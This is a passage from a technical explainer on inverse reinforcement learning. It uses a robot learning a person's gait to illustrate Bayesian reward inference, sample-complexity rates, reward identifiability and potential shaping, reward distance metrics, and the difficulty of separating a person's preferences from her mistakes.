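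A robot's designer has to choose among these readings. If A and C were mistakes, the robot should always use B. If the walker enjoys variety, the robot might use A, B and C in the same proportions as she did. If she had private reasons for using A and C, such as a stiff ankle on some mornings, the robot has no reason to use them.

In a simulated helicopter test, Ziebart and colleagues generated five imperfect flights by adding randomness to a controller designed to hover. They fitted a cost function to the flights, treating the variation as noise, and computed the best controller for that function. This controller did at least as well as the demonstrations on the original cost function. Maximum margin planning did badly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. Treating the variation as noise was correct in this test because the researchers had added it, but nobody knows in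 advance which part of the variation in a person's walk is noise.

### Keeping a distribution over rewards

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning as finding a distribution over reward functions. The 2008 method's distribution is over paths, however, and it returns one set of weights. The method that does keep a distribution over rewards dates from 2007, when Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied Bayes' rule:

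P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × exp(α Σ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R)) / Z(R).

The prior P(R) is how plausible each reward function was before anyone watched the walker. The rest of the expression is the likelihood. In it, Q* is the value of taking the demonstrated action and behaving optimally afterwards, and α measures confidence in the demonstrator, much as β does above. Z(R) makes the probabilities of the possible actions add up to 1. The result is the posterior, the plausibility of each reward function after the demonstrations.

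In the gait example, suppose there are only three candidates for the weights on speed and smoothness, (4, 2), (3, 3) and (2, 4), all equally plausible at first, and take α = 1. Under these candidates, the probability of gait B is 49, 55 and 49 per cent respectively. Seeing B once barely changes the posterior. After ten walks, all in gait B, the candidate (3, 3) has a probability of 60 per cent and the other two have 20 per cent each.

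Now suppose the robot's legs can produce only A and C. With weights (4, 2) A is better by 1.4, with (2, 4) C is better by 1.4, and with (3, 3) they tie. The posterior gives a 40 per cent chance that the choice matters a good deal, which we would miss if we used only the best-fitting candidate, (3, 3). More walks like the first ten won't settle which gait is better. Seeing the person choose between A and C would help more. If she chose A once, the probability of (4, 2) would rise to 32 per cent and that of (2, 4) would fall to 8 per cent.

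The posterior's spread matters less if the robot has to act at once. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the posterior's mean reward also has the lowest expected loss. This holds because a fixed policy's value is linear in the rewards, so its value under the mean reward equals its average value over the posterior. A cautious designer may still want to know the spread, since the theorem concerns the expected loss and not the worst plausible one.

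Some researchers recommend the mean over the single most probable reward when the posterior has several peaks. But the mean can misrepresent a person's taste. If half the probability is on someone who loves speed and half on someone who loves smoothness, the mean describes a person with moderate tastes, to whom the posterior assigns no probability.

The prior keeps the weights finite when the walker shows only B. With a standard normal prior on each weight, the most probable weights are about 0.9 after ten walks and 4.8 after a hundred. Priors also explain some conventions in older methods. If the demonstrator's policy is optimal and completely known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards near zero.

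For larger problems, Ramachandran and Amir explore the posterior with a random walk over reward functions. At each step, the algorithm proposes a small change to the current reward function and accepts it with a probability that depends on how plausible the new function is. It keeps the current optimal policy and repairs it when necessary, which takes much less computation than solving the forward problem from scratch. In randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the method recovered rewards and policies with less error than Ng and Russell's algorithm. The simulated demonstrators were imperfect, but they pursued a reward. The model does not account for systematic errors, such as a habit that the walker would like to lose.

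### Neural networks and continuous movement

A more flexible reward function can express the second walker's preference for moderate speed without an extra hand-made feature. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* models the reward as a smooth function of the features. It fits the function's values at chosen points by maximizing the sum of the demonstrations' log-likelihood and a term for how plausible the function is. Rewards between those points are interpolated, so the reward for a gait that nobody demonstrated depends on the assumed smoothness.

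Neural networks can also take joint angles or other raw measurements as inputs, which reduces the need to list features by hand. If R_θ is the network's reward with parameters θ, the gradient keeps the form it had before:

average of ∂R_θ/∂θ over the demonstrations − its average over the model's own behaviour.

Finding the model's behaviour for each new reward still takes the most computation. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) describes the common two-loop arrangement. The outer loop changes the reward to widen the gap between the demonstrations and the learned behaviour, and the inner loop trains the policy to close it. Adversarial training is closely related to this scheme.

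Torques and joint angles vary continuously, so the sum in Z becomes an integral that usually has no simple formula. Ziebart and colleagues give a closed-form solution for linear dynamics with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost function, but the dynamics of walking are not linear. According to the literature review in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025), some methods for continuous control therefore approximate the problem near a locally optimal movement, where a quadratic function is often accurate enough.

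When the reward is quadratic, a more consistent demonstrator gets a larger weight. Suppose the reward for a step of length x metres is −w(x − 0.6)². The exponential rule then makes step length normally distributed around 0.6 with variance 1/(2w). A walker whose steps have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres gets w = 50, and one with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres gets w = 200. The second walker may care more about her step length, or her legs may swing more regularly.

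### How fast the estimate improves with data

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) studied reward functions that are weighted sums of known features. They proved that the squared error in the weights and the excess mismatch between the predicted and demonstrated movements both fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier results for the excess mismatch gave a rate of 1/√n. At the new rate, ten times as many demonstrations reduce the excess mismatch tenfold, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate.

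They measure the error so that a mistake counts for more if it changes the predicted movement more. The three gaits show why this is sensible. After 100 walks by the person who uses B 60 per cent of the time, standard large-sample theory gives a standard error of about 0.45 for the difference between her two weights and about 1.4 for their sum, which is 7.3. We can therefore estimate the balance between speed and smoothness from the recording three times as precisely as her consistency. This helps anyone choosing a gait for a robot, because the balance decides which gait scores best.

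The guarantee requires independent demonstrations, bounded features, known dynamics, a fixed inverse temperature and enough variety in behaviour that changing the weights in any direction has some effect. The demonstrations need not cover every state, and the walker need not fit the model. If the walker doesn't fit, the weights converge to the best available fit, which may not describe anyone's preferences, and the mismatch levels off at whatever that fit can't explain. The result is proved mathematically but not tested in experiments.

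Copying can reach the same 1/n rate when a simple policy with equally few parameters fits the demonstrator. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, ignoring the computation required, learning a reward is better when the behaviour follows from a simple reward but is hard to describe directly as a policy. Whether this is true of a preferred gait has to be tested.

When the dynamics are random, matching features can make luck look like preference. If a walker slips on three walks out of ten when the ice should have caused one slip, this method underestimates how much she minds slipping. Maximum likelihood avoids this error because it scores only her actions in the situations she met. But its objective is no longer concave under random dynamics, so a search may stop at a poor answer. Nobody yet knows whether an algorithm can use the data as efficiently as possible and still be practical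 to compute.

The error bounds are weaker without a short list of features. Belomestny and colleagues first estimate the walker's policy and then work out a reward from it. When the soft values Q are roughly twice differentiable in d state variables, their bound on the squared error of the reward falls as N^(−4/(4+d)), apart from logarithmic factors, where N is the number of recorded steps. Halving the bound takes about three times as much data with two state variables, and 64 times as much with twenty, such as ten joint angles and ten velocities. They also prove a lower bound that falls at the same rate, so no estimator can improve on this rate without further assumptions.

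These results assume a finite set of actions, none of which is ever extremely improbable, and a recording that soon becomes independent of where it started. Neighbouring frames of a walk are nearly identical, so they are not independent samples. A minute of film at 50 frames a second has 3,000 frames, but if the movement takes a second to become unpredictable, they count as only about 60 independent samples in the bound.

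Capturing rare situations takes many recordings, whatever the method. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) bounds the probability of missing a state that the demonstrator sometimes visits. If there are 1,000 such states and the rarest appears in one walk out of a hundred, the bound requires nearly 1,000 walks to see them all with 95 per cent confidence. Stumbles and recoveries are probably among the rare states.

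*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that small errors in the estimated policy can also hide a simple reward by destroying its sparsity, the property of having few nonzero values. A walker who cares only about avoiding one wet patch might then appear to have slight preferences all over the room. To address this, the paper proposes looking for a simple reward among all those consistent with the estimated policy to within sampling error.

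Many rewards produce exactly the same soft policy, so by convention Belomestny and colleagues choose the one with the smallest mean square over the states and actions that the walker visits. More recordings bring their estimate closer to that reward, but even with unlimited data the estimate may differ from the walker's actual reward.

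## Why many reward functions explain the same behaviour

Several reward functions can predict exactly the same recorded walks, no matter how many walks an observer records. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question back to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal behaviour reveals the coefficients of a quadratic cost function. They draw on economics to explain why the question matters. Any reward that fits a person's behaviour is enough to imitate her in her present surroundings, but predicting what she would do in different surroundings requires her actual reward. Using the reward in a robot with different legs, or on a different floor, is a change of surroundings in this sense.

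An example with two states and two actions can show most of the difficulty. A walker is in left stance or right stance, depending on which foot carries her weight. She can step, which shifts her weight to the other foot, or stand still. Each step has a reward of 1, standing still has a reward of 0, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. Stepping forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 from either foot. Standing still once and then stepping forever is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so stepping is optimal.

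### Rewards that fit an optimal walker

Suppose the recordings show a walker stepping every time. A reward of zero everywhere fits them because it makes every policy optimal, so excluding it requires an extra assumption. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) considers an optimal demonstrator who takes every optimal action some of the time. If such a walker never stands, standing must be strictly worse than stepping, which excludes the zero reward.

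Rewards multiplied by a positive number, such as 2 for each step, also fit the behaviour. So does a harsher penalty for standing, since stepping is still best if standing earns −5.

Even more reward functions fit the recordings when there are states that she never visits. Suppose she could also drop to her knees from left stance, and could then stay down or get up. A reward function might give 5 for every moment on her knees, which is worth 50 if she stays there, and subtract 40 for going down. Going down is then worth −40 + 0.9 × 50 = 5, less than the 10 she gets from walking. This reward function explains the recordings perfectly, but a robot that used it would stay on its knees if someone knocked it over. Recordings of healthy walking contain few falls, so real data has this gap.

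All the rewards that fit have a common form. With R(s, a) as the average reward over the possible next states,

R(s, a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] − g(s, a).

Here v(s) can be any number for each state. The gap g(s, a) is zero for the actions she takes and positive for the actions she avoids. In a state she never visits, any action can have the zero gap. Skalse and colleagues prove that only rewards of this form fit. These rewards make up the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function consistent with the demonstrations under a stated model of the demonstrator. The original reward has v = 10 on both feet and a gap of 1 for standing. If the reward must be a weighted sum of two features, as in the three-gait example, the set shrinks to a wedge of weights.

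### Potential shaping

The freedom to choose v has a name from an earlier problem. Engineers often add hints to a reward function so that a robot learns faster, and they want the hints to leave the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a type of hint that always does so. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add its discounted change to every reward:

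R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole walk, the added terms cancel in pairs until only −Φ(s₀) remains. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second adds γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), so the Φ(s₁) terms cancel, and later terms cancel the same way. Every policy's value from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) also proves a converse, that any change to the reward other than positive scaling or potential-based shaping can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. For example, if a robot earns 1 for every step towards the door and loses nothing for steps away from it, it may do best by pacing to and fro. With a potential based on the distance to the door, the robot would lose that reward when it retreated.

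A walker's choices do not depend on Φ, which reassures an engineer but prevents an observer from inferring Φ from those choices. If the potential is 0 on the left foot and 10 on the right, a step from the left foot earns 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 10, and a step from the right earns 1 + 0 − 10 = −9. Standing earns 0 on the left foot and 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 on the right.

| Stance and action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original value, if she steps forever afterwards | Shaped value, if she steps forever afterwards |
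|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, step | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Left, stand | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Right, step | 1 | −9 | 10 | 0 |
| Right, stand | 0 | −1 | 9 | −1 |

Under both rewards, stepping is better than standing by exactly 1, whichever foot the walker is on. Someone reading the shaped rewards might conclude that she loves stepping off her left foot and hates stepping off her right. The original rewards are the same for both feet, and they explain her behaviour as well as the shaped ones do.

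### What a soft-optimal walker reveals

A soft-optimal walker follows the soft Bellman equation of the previous section, so she uses every action with some probability. With the original rewards and a temperature λ of 1 (λ is the inverse of the factor β), she steps 73 per cent of the time. If a step earned 2, she would step 88 per cent of the time, and if standing earned −5, 99.8 per cent. An observer who knows λ can therefore rule out both of these rewards, but could not do so by watching an optimal walker.

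The observer still can't rule out shaping. Cao and colleagues' theorem takes a policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of the state. Exactly one reward function then has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

This is the earlier form with the gap fixed at −λ log π(a | s).

One direction of the proof shows that every reward that explains the policy has the form given by the formula. A soft-optimal policy satisfies λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. Solving for R gives the formula, with the reward's own soft value V in place of v.

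For the other direction, choose any v and define R by the formula. Then R(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] equals v(s) + λ log π(a | s). In the soft Bellman equation, this gives

λ log Σ exp((v(s) + λ log π(a | s)) / λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a | s) = v(s),

because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the equation. The equation has only one solution, since each pass of the recursion shrinks any error by at least the factor γ. That makes v the soft value, and π the soft-optimal policy.

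If two rewards explain the same policy and have soft values v₁ and v₂, subtracting one formula from the other shows that the rewards differ by potential shaping with Φ = v₁ − v₂. The walker's policy therefore identifies her reward only up to shaping. In the example, v = 13.13 on both feet gives the original rewards, while 13.13 on the left and 3.13 on the right gives the shaped ones.

Cao and colleagues explain the result by counting. A model with 1,000 states and five actions has 5,000 rewards. The five action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only 4,000 independent numbers, which leaves one free number per state. Belomestny and colleagues prove the same result for continuous states such as joint angles, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend results of this kind to continuous actions.

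Setting v = 0 everywhere gives R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s), so the logarithm of the walker's policy, scaled by λ, is always a reward that explains her behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that fitting a reward of this form is the same optimisation problem as copying her actions by maximum likelihood. A perfect fit therefore doesn't show that an algorithm has learned more than how to copy her.

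The sources of ambiguity then sort as follows, assuming unlimited data and a known temperature.

| Alternative reward | Walker who is always optimal | Soft-optimal walker |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | Fits, unless she is sure to use all tied actions | Fits only if she acts at random |
| Original multiplied by a positive number | Fits | Does not fit |
| Larger penalties for actions she avoids | Fits | Does not fit |
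| Potential shaping | Fits | Fits |
| Different rewards in states she could reach but doesn't | Fits if going there stays unattractive | No such states, because she eventually tries everything |
| Different rewards in states nobody can reach | Fits | Fits |

Skalse and colleagues show that the second column also holds for demonstrators who apply the exponential rule to ordinary optimal values. A real recording may contain no falls, so the soft-optimal walker's advantage on unvisited states is smaller than the table suggests. If the observer doesn't know the temperature, multiplying the reward by a positive number again gives a reward that fits the behaviour.

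### The same rewards on a slippery floor

The shaped rewards are harmless on the walker's floor, since a robot there would step whichever table it used. Now suppose an engineer stores the shaped rewards as four fixed numbers and moves the robot to a floor where steps from the left foot still work, but half the steps from the right foot slip and leave it in right stance.

Under the original rewards, every attempted step earns 1 wherever it lands, so stepping forever is still worth 10 from either foot. The shaped numbers give a different answer:

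| Policy on the slippery floor | Original rewards: left, right | Frozen shaped rewards: left, right |
|---|---|---|
| Keep stepping | 10, 10 | −17.9, −31.0 |
| Step from the left, stop on the right | 1, 0 | 1, −10 |

With the shaped rewards, stopping on the right foot gives a reward of −1 at every moment, which totals −10 after discounting. Trying one step before stopping is worth −9 + 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × (−10)) = −13.05, which is worse. The robot therefore steps onto its right foot and stays there, although the person whose walk it learned from would have kept going.

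On the dry floor, the robot received a reward of −9 for stepping from its right foot and 10 for the next step from its left. On the slippery floor, it often receives the −9 but stays on its right foot. If the engineer recomputed the shaping for the new floor, the average reward for a step from the right would be 1 + 0.9 × (½ × 0 + ½ × 10) − 10 = −4.5. Counting later rewards, stepping from the right would be worth 0 and standing −1, so the robot would keep stepping. This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, which covers shaping recomputed for each environment. But a learner that returns four numbers doesn't separate the shaping from the rest of the reward, so the engineer can't tell what to recompute.

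The size of the change matters too. With a potential of 10, the robot stops only if more than about 19 per cent of its steps from the right foot slip. When half of those steps slip, it stops only if the right foot's potential exceeds the left's by more than about 3.2. A learned reward may therefore still work after a modest change of floor, but its fit to the recordings doesn't show how large a change would make it fail.

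Storing a reward for each outcome of a step wouldn't be enough. A slip that starts and ends on the right foot never happens on the dry floor, so the recordings put no limit on its reward. Even if every other reward keeps its original value, any reward below −1.9 for this slip makes the robot stop on its right foot. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if rewards may depend on the next state, then wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward that fits the old behaviour can be chosen to have any average value under the new dynamics. They give the move from a simulator to a real robot as an example. A robot's legs differ from a person's in almost every state, so in theory recordings of a person put almost no limit on the robot's average rewards.

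The theorem shows that such rewards exist, but an algorithm may not return one. Which reward it returns depends on the learning method's defaults, such as a preference for small or smooth rewards. If rewards can depend only on the current state and action, this source of ambiguity disappears, but the ambiguity from reward shaping remains.

Whether this ambiguity is a problem depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues formalise this by grouping together all rewards that would produce the same data. The data are sufficient for a given use if all the rewards within each group would give the same result in that use. Demonstrations are sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the environment where they were recorded, but generally not for a new body or floor.

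### Watching her in more than one setting

Recording the walker on both floors would let an observer tell the two reward tables apart. With the original rewards, a soft-optimal walker steps from her right foot 73 per cent of the time on either floor. With the frozen shaped rewards, she would do so 73 per cent of the time on the dry floor but only 8 per cent on the slippery one.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments identify the reward up to an added constant if they meet one condition. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same altered reward, which would then fit both sets of recordings. The two floors in the example meet the condition for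 identification, and so do two discount factors, such as 0.9 and 0.5, on the dry floor alone. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on the same idea, with two experts who share a reward but act under different dynamics.

This assumes that the reward is the same in both settings. An experimenter can change a walker's dynamics with a slope, ankle weights or a slippery mat, but a person on ice may start to care about things she ignored on carpet. She may also have more practice walking on one surface than the other, in which case the model of how she chooses is wrong for one of them. Discount factors are harder to vary, because an experimenter can't set how much a person cares about the future.

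The settings also have to differ enough for the method to work in practice. A slightly damp floor would satisfy the theorem but be useless. In the example, the observer recovers the difference in potential between the feet by dividing a combination of measured log-probabilities by 0.9 times the slip rate. If one step in a hundred slips, this division magnifies sampling errors at least fifty times as much as if half the steps slip.

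Even the leftover constant can matter. In a walk that never ends, adding 2 to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. But if the walk ends at the door and each step has a reward of −1, adding 2 makes each step worth +1, and the robot does best by never reaching the door.

Observing the walker up to a deadline can replace observing her in the second environment. Her last action in a walk of fixed length depends only on the immediate reward, because no rewards follow it. For that action, the original rewards predict a step from the right foot 73 per cent of the time, and the shaped rewards predict it 0.03 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that if a reward doesn't change over time and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states, behaviour up to a known end identifies the reward up to an added constant. In the example, two actions per walk are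 enough. The observer also has to know how much the walker cares about where she finishes. If she might place a penalty of 10 on ending on her right foot, both reward tables fit her behaviour again.

### Assuming something about the reward

When there is only one setting, the observer can narrow the set by assuming something about the reward. Economists often fix the reward of one action in advance, which Kang attributes to Magnac and Thesmar. If standing earns 0 in both stances, the shaped table is impossible, because it gives −1 for standing on the right. Once the reward for standing is known, only one v fits the formula, and it determines every other reward. This is a strong assumption, though, because someone with a sore right knee does not get the same reward from standing on the right leg as on the left.

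Another common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. This rules out most shaping, because the discounted change in a potential usually depends on the action. According to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, one adversarial method learns a state-only reward to separate the reward from shaping so that it will transfer.

Cao and colleagues give the exact condition under which the assumption works when each action has only one possible outcome. Two states are linked if there is some state, possibly one of the two, from which a person can reach either with a single action. The walker's two stances are linked, because from left stance she can step to the right or stay on the left. The observer can identify a state-only reward, up to a constant, exactly when chains of links connect all the states.

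The condition fails if the walker has no option of standing. Suppose every action from left stance leads to right stance and every action from right stance leads to left, as in steady walking. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to every reward on the left foot and subtracting 10 from every reward on the right changes no decision, because the 9 and the discounted 10 cancel. A recording of uninterrupted walking therefore can't show how much the walker prefers one phase of her stride to the other. Pauses and changes of direction help because they break the alternation.

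The state-only assumption can also be false, and sometimes the data contradict it. Suppose the walker steps more often than she stands still, whichever foot she is on. Her preference for stepping when on her left foot implies that right stance is worth more than left stance, and the same preference on her right foot implies the opposite, so no reward that depends only on her stance can explain both. An observer could add her speed to the state, but much of what people may care about in a gait, such as effort, depends on the muscles she uses and hence on her actions. For such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest using least squares to find a reward that depends on the action as little as possible.

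Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed and smoothness, also removes most of the ambiguity from shaping, because most potentials can't be written that way. Some ambiguity remains if a feature is itself a shaping term. For example, if one feature is the discounted change in hip height, 0.9 times the next height minus the current one, any weight on it fits the behaviour equally well. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the curvature of the fitting objective to identify which combinations of weights the data can determine. Researchers can therefore check for flat directions, in which changing the weights doesn't affect the fit, before interpreting the weights.

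Another way to choose among the possible reward functions is to prefer a sparse one. The 2025 paper *Efficient Reward Identification* gives the example of someone who moves from A to B, who may like B or dislike A. It studies rewards that can change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because each state can have a different reward at every moment. One of its algorithms provably finds a reward with the fewest possible changes. It works backwards from the end of the task, extending each stretch for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour, and then begins a new stretch.

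If a person walks to the door and then turns back to the window, the algorithm could find the moment when her goal changed. A second method looks for the fewest features that can explain the behaviour, without being given the features in advance. Both methods assume that people's rewards are simple. This assumption helps when the observer wants a readable explanation, but a person's taste in movement may have many small components, and the data fit the simple reward no better than the others that explain the same behaviour.

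### Keeping the whole set

An observer can also avoid choosing a single reward function. Skalse and colleagues recommend describing which reward functions the data can't distinguish and then checking whether the differences matter for the intended use. On the dry floor, every reward in the soft-optimal walker's feasible set makes stepping the best action, so a designer can go ahead without choosing between them. On the slippery floor, some of those rewards make stopping on the right foot the best action, so she needs more information.

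The full set is often too large to guide a decision, since its potentials have no upper limit. A bound would help. If the designer had reason to believe that the walker values left stance at most 3 more than right stance, stepping would be optimal on the slippery floor too under every remaining reward. That bound would be another assumption, but a milder one than picking a single reward. Belomestny and colleagues list work on estimating the feasible set from limited data, and on how much performance a robot can lose by using an arbitrary member of the set in a new environment.

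Other kinds of data can directly narrow the set of possible reward functions. If someone compares two short fragments of movement, one step from the left foot and one from the right, she would be indifferent under the original rewards but strongly prefer the first under the shaped rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible transition. This holds if people make errors according to the exponential rule and judge each fragment by the rewards within it, ignoring where it leads. Comparisons of complete walks alone cannot detect potentials that are equal in all starting states.

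All of these results assume that the observer has the right model of how the person chooses. If the observer knows neither her goals nor her mistakes, he can explain the same walk by either one.

### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

A researcher who knows the true reward in a simulator can't judge a learned reward by subtracting one from the other. The shaped table differs from the original by up to 10, yet both lead to the same walk on the dry floor. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes harmless differences before it compares. It replaces each reward with

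R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM,

where m(s) is the average reward from state s over random actions and next states, and M is the average of m over all states. Any potential cancels out of this expression. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, which removes differences of scale, and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). The result is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

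For the four transitions that can happen on the dry floor, the adjusted rewards in both tables are 0.5 for stepping and −0.5 for standing, so the distance between the tables is 0. If a slip from the right foot is added with equal weight, its adjusted reward is 0.5 in the original table and −8.5 in the frozen shaped one, and the distance rises to 0.80. What EPIC can detect therefore depends on the choice of transitions. Its averages also include transitions that can never happen, for which a learned reward may be arbitrary.

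STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), published by Joar Skalse and colleagues in 2023, can use the actual dynamics in the first step. One version picks a fixed policy and computes, for each of the two rewards, how much better or worse each action is than following that policy. It then rescales both results to length 1 and measures the ordinary distance between them. With "always step" as the fixed policy, the distance between the original and shaped tables is 0 on the dry floor and 1.998 on the slippery floor, where 2 would mean exactly opposite rewards. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a distance gives upper and lower bounds on the most a robot could lose by pursuing one reward when the other is the true one. These bounds apply to the environment whose dynamics were used, so a researcher studying transfer has to compute the distance for the new body or floor.

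A researcher who doesn't know a person's true reward for walking can still compare the rewards learned from that person on two days, or on a level floor and a slope. If the distance between the two rewards is larger than sampling error would produce, that suggests at least one of them isn't a stable preference that the person keeps across days or surfaces. A small distance is harder to interpret, since a sore knee on both days would also make the rewards agree.

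## When the demonstration is not what the person wants

The methods described so far assume that the observer knows how a person turns her reward into movement, whether she always takes the best action or only takes better actions more often. Real people also make systematic mistakes, and an observer who misjudges those mistakes infers the wrong reward. A better model of human error would help with this, but it would not solve a second problem. Even if a person makes no mistakes and walks in the best way for her own body, she may not want a robot to walk like that.

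### Opposite rewards behind the same walk

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what behaviour can reveal about someone whose rationality is unknown. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A person's policy is the output of a planner applied to a reward. The planner is whatever turns her reward into actions, including her biases, false beliefs and limited foresight.
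2. An observer sees only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann let him know it perfectly, so more recordings would tell him nothing new.
3. Many pairs of planner and reward produce that same policy. For any reward at all, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour.
4. Preferring the simplest pair doesn't single out the right one.
5. The observer therefore needs assumptions that he can't get from watching.

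The three gaits illustrate the third step. Suppose the walker's true weights are 2 for speed and 1 for smoothness, and she chooses B. At least four explanations fit her choice.

| Explanation | Reward for A, B, C | How she chooses | Her gait | Best gait for a robot with this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, true weights | 2.2, 2.3, 1.5 | Highest reward | B | B |
| Anti-rational, opposite weights | −2.2, −2.3, −1.5 | Lowest reward | B | C |
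| Indifferent, no reward | 0, 0, 0 | B, whatever the reward | B | Any |
| Greedy, rewarded for whatever she does | 0, 1, 0 | Highest immediate reward | B | B |

A robot that adopted the second explanation would use gait C, which she likes least. A robot that adopted the fourth would copy her, but it would have no basis for choosing another gait if it couldn't produce gait B. If the walker were rational, the observer could remove much of the ambiguity by watching her on different floors. That may not help here, because an anti-rational planner can fit her behaviour on every floor. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the robot follows, there is some reward for which its shortfall is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

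The fourth step is surprising because a preference for simplicity usually solves this kind of inference problem. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In the simplest pair that fits the walker, running the planner on the reward gives her policy. A few more lines of code turn that policy into the indifferent planner with no reward, or into the greedy planner with a reward for whatever she does, so both of these pairs are almost as simple as the simplest one. Two minus signs turn the true pair into the anti-rational one, so those two are also about equally simple. The proof assumes a programming language in which these operations are short. Someone could design a language that gives the true pair the shortest program, but only if they already knew which pair was true.

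Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the true pair is much more complicated than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour a wrong answer. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and an accurate planner would have to include such details. The conjecture seems plausible for human behaviour as a whole, but less obviously true of a narrow task such as crossing a room.

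### What an observer can add

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The weak assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random is enough to exclude the anti-rational walker. We can also exclude the indifferent walker if we assume that she would walk differently if she wanted something different.

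Few people would object to either assumption, so the extreme pairs pose little threat to research on gait. More ordinary alternatives are harder to exclude. Someone who takes short steps may prefer them, or she may have kept a habit from an old injury, and we can't tell which from general beliefs about human rationality.

Another reply is to study the planner in tasks where the reward is known. A researcher could ask the walker to cross the room as fast as she can. Any inefficiency must then come from her planning or her body, and the researcher can allow for it when he interprets her ordinary walk. This assumes that she accepted the instruction as her goal and that she plans an ordinary walk the same way she plans a fast one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases from demonstrations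 across similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

The observer can also look for evidence other than the behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think from his confidence that his cards are better. Her action is the same in both cases, though the rewards are exact opposites. If we could inspect her reasoning, and knew which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner, we could see which she was using to estimate her chances. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would be more practical, though interpreting that also requires normative assumptions.

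### How wrong can the model be?

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much errors in the model distort the learned reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask when a learner with unlimited data will still learn a good enough reward despite assuming the wrong model of the demonstrator.

A learner that assumes the walker always acts optimally can infer the wrong reward if she departs from optimal behaviour in any way. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer a reward with the right optimal policies as long as she takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, however she distributes her other choices. That is enough if the robot can use her favourite gait. Otherwise the robot needs the right ranking of the other gaits, which the learner can be sure of only if it is wrong about nothing except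 how consistently she chooses.

All of the standard models require accurate dynamics, which include the condition of the walker's knee. Suppose a short step has a reward of 0.6, a successful long step has a reward of 1 and a stumble has a reward of −9. With her bad knee, one long step in ten ends in a stumble, so the average reward for a long step is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, and she mostly takes short ones. An observer who believes that her long steps always succeed concludes that she prefers short steps by 0.6. In fact, she would prefer long steps by 0.4 if they were safe, so a robot with sound legs would learn the opposite of her preference.

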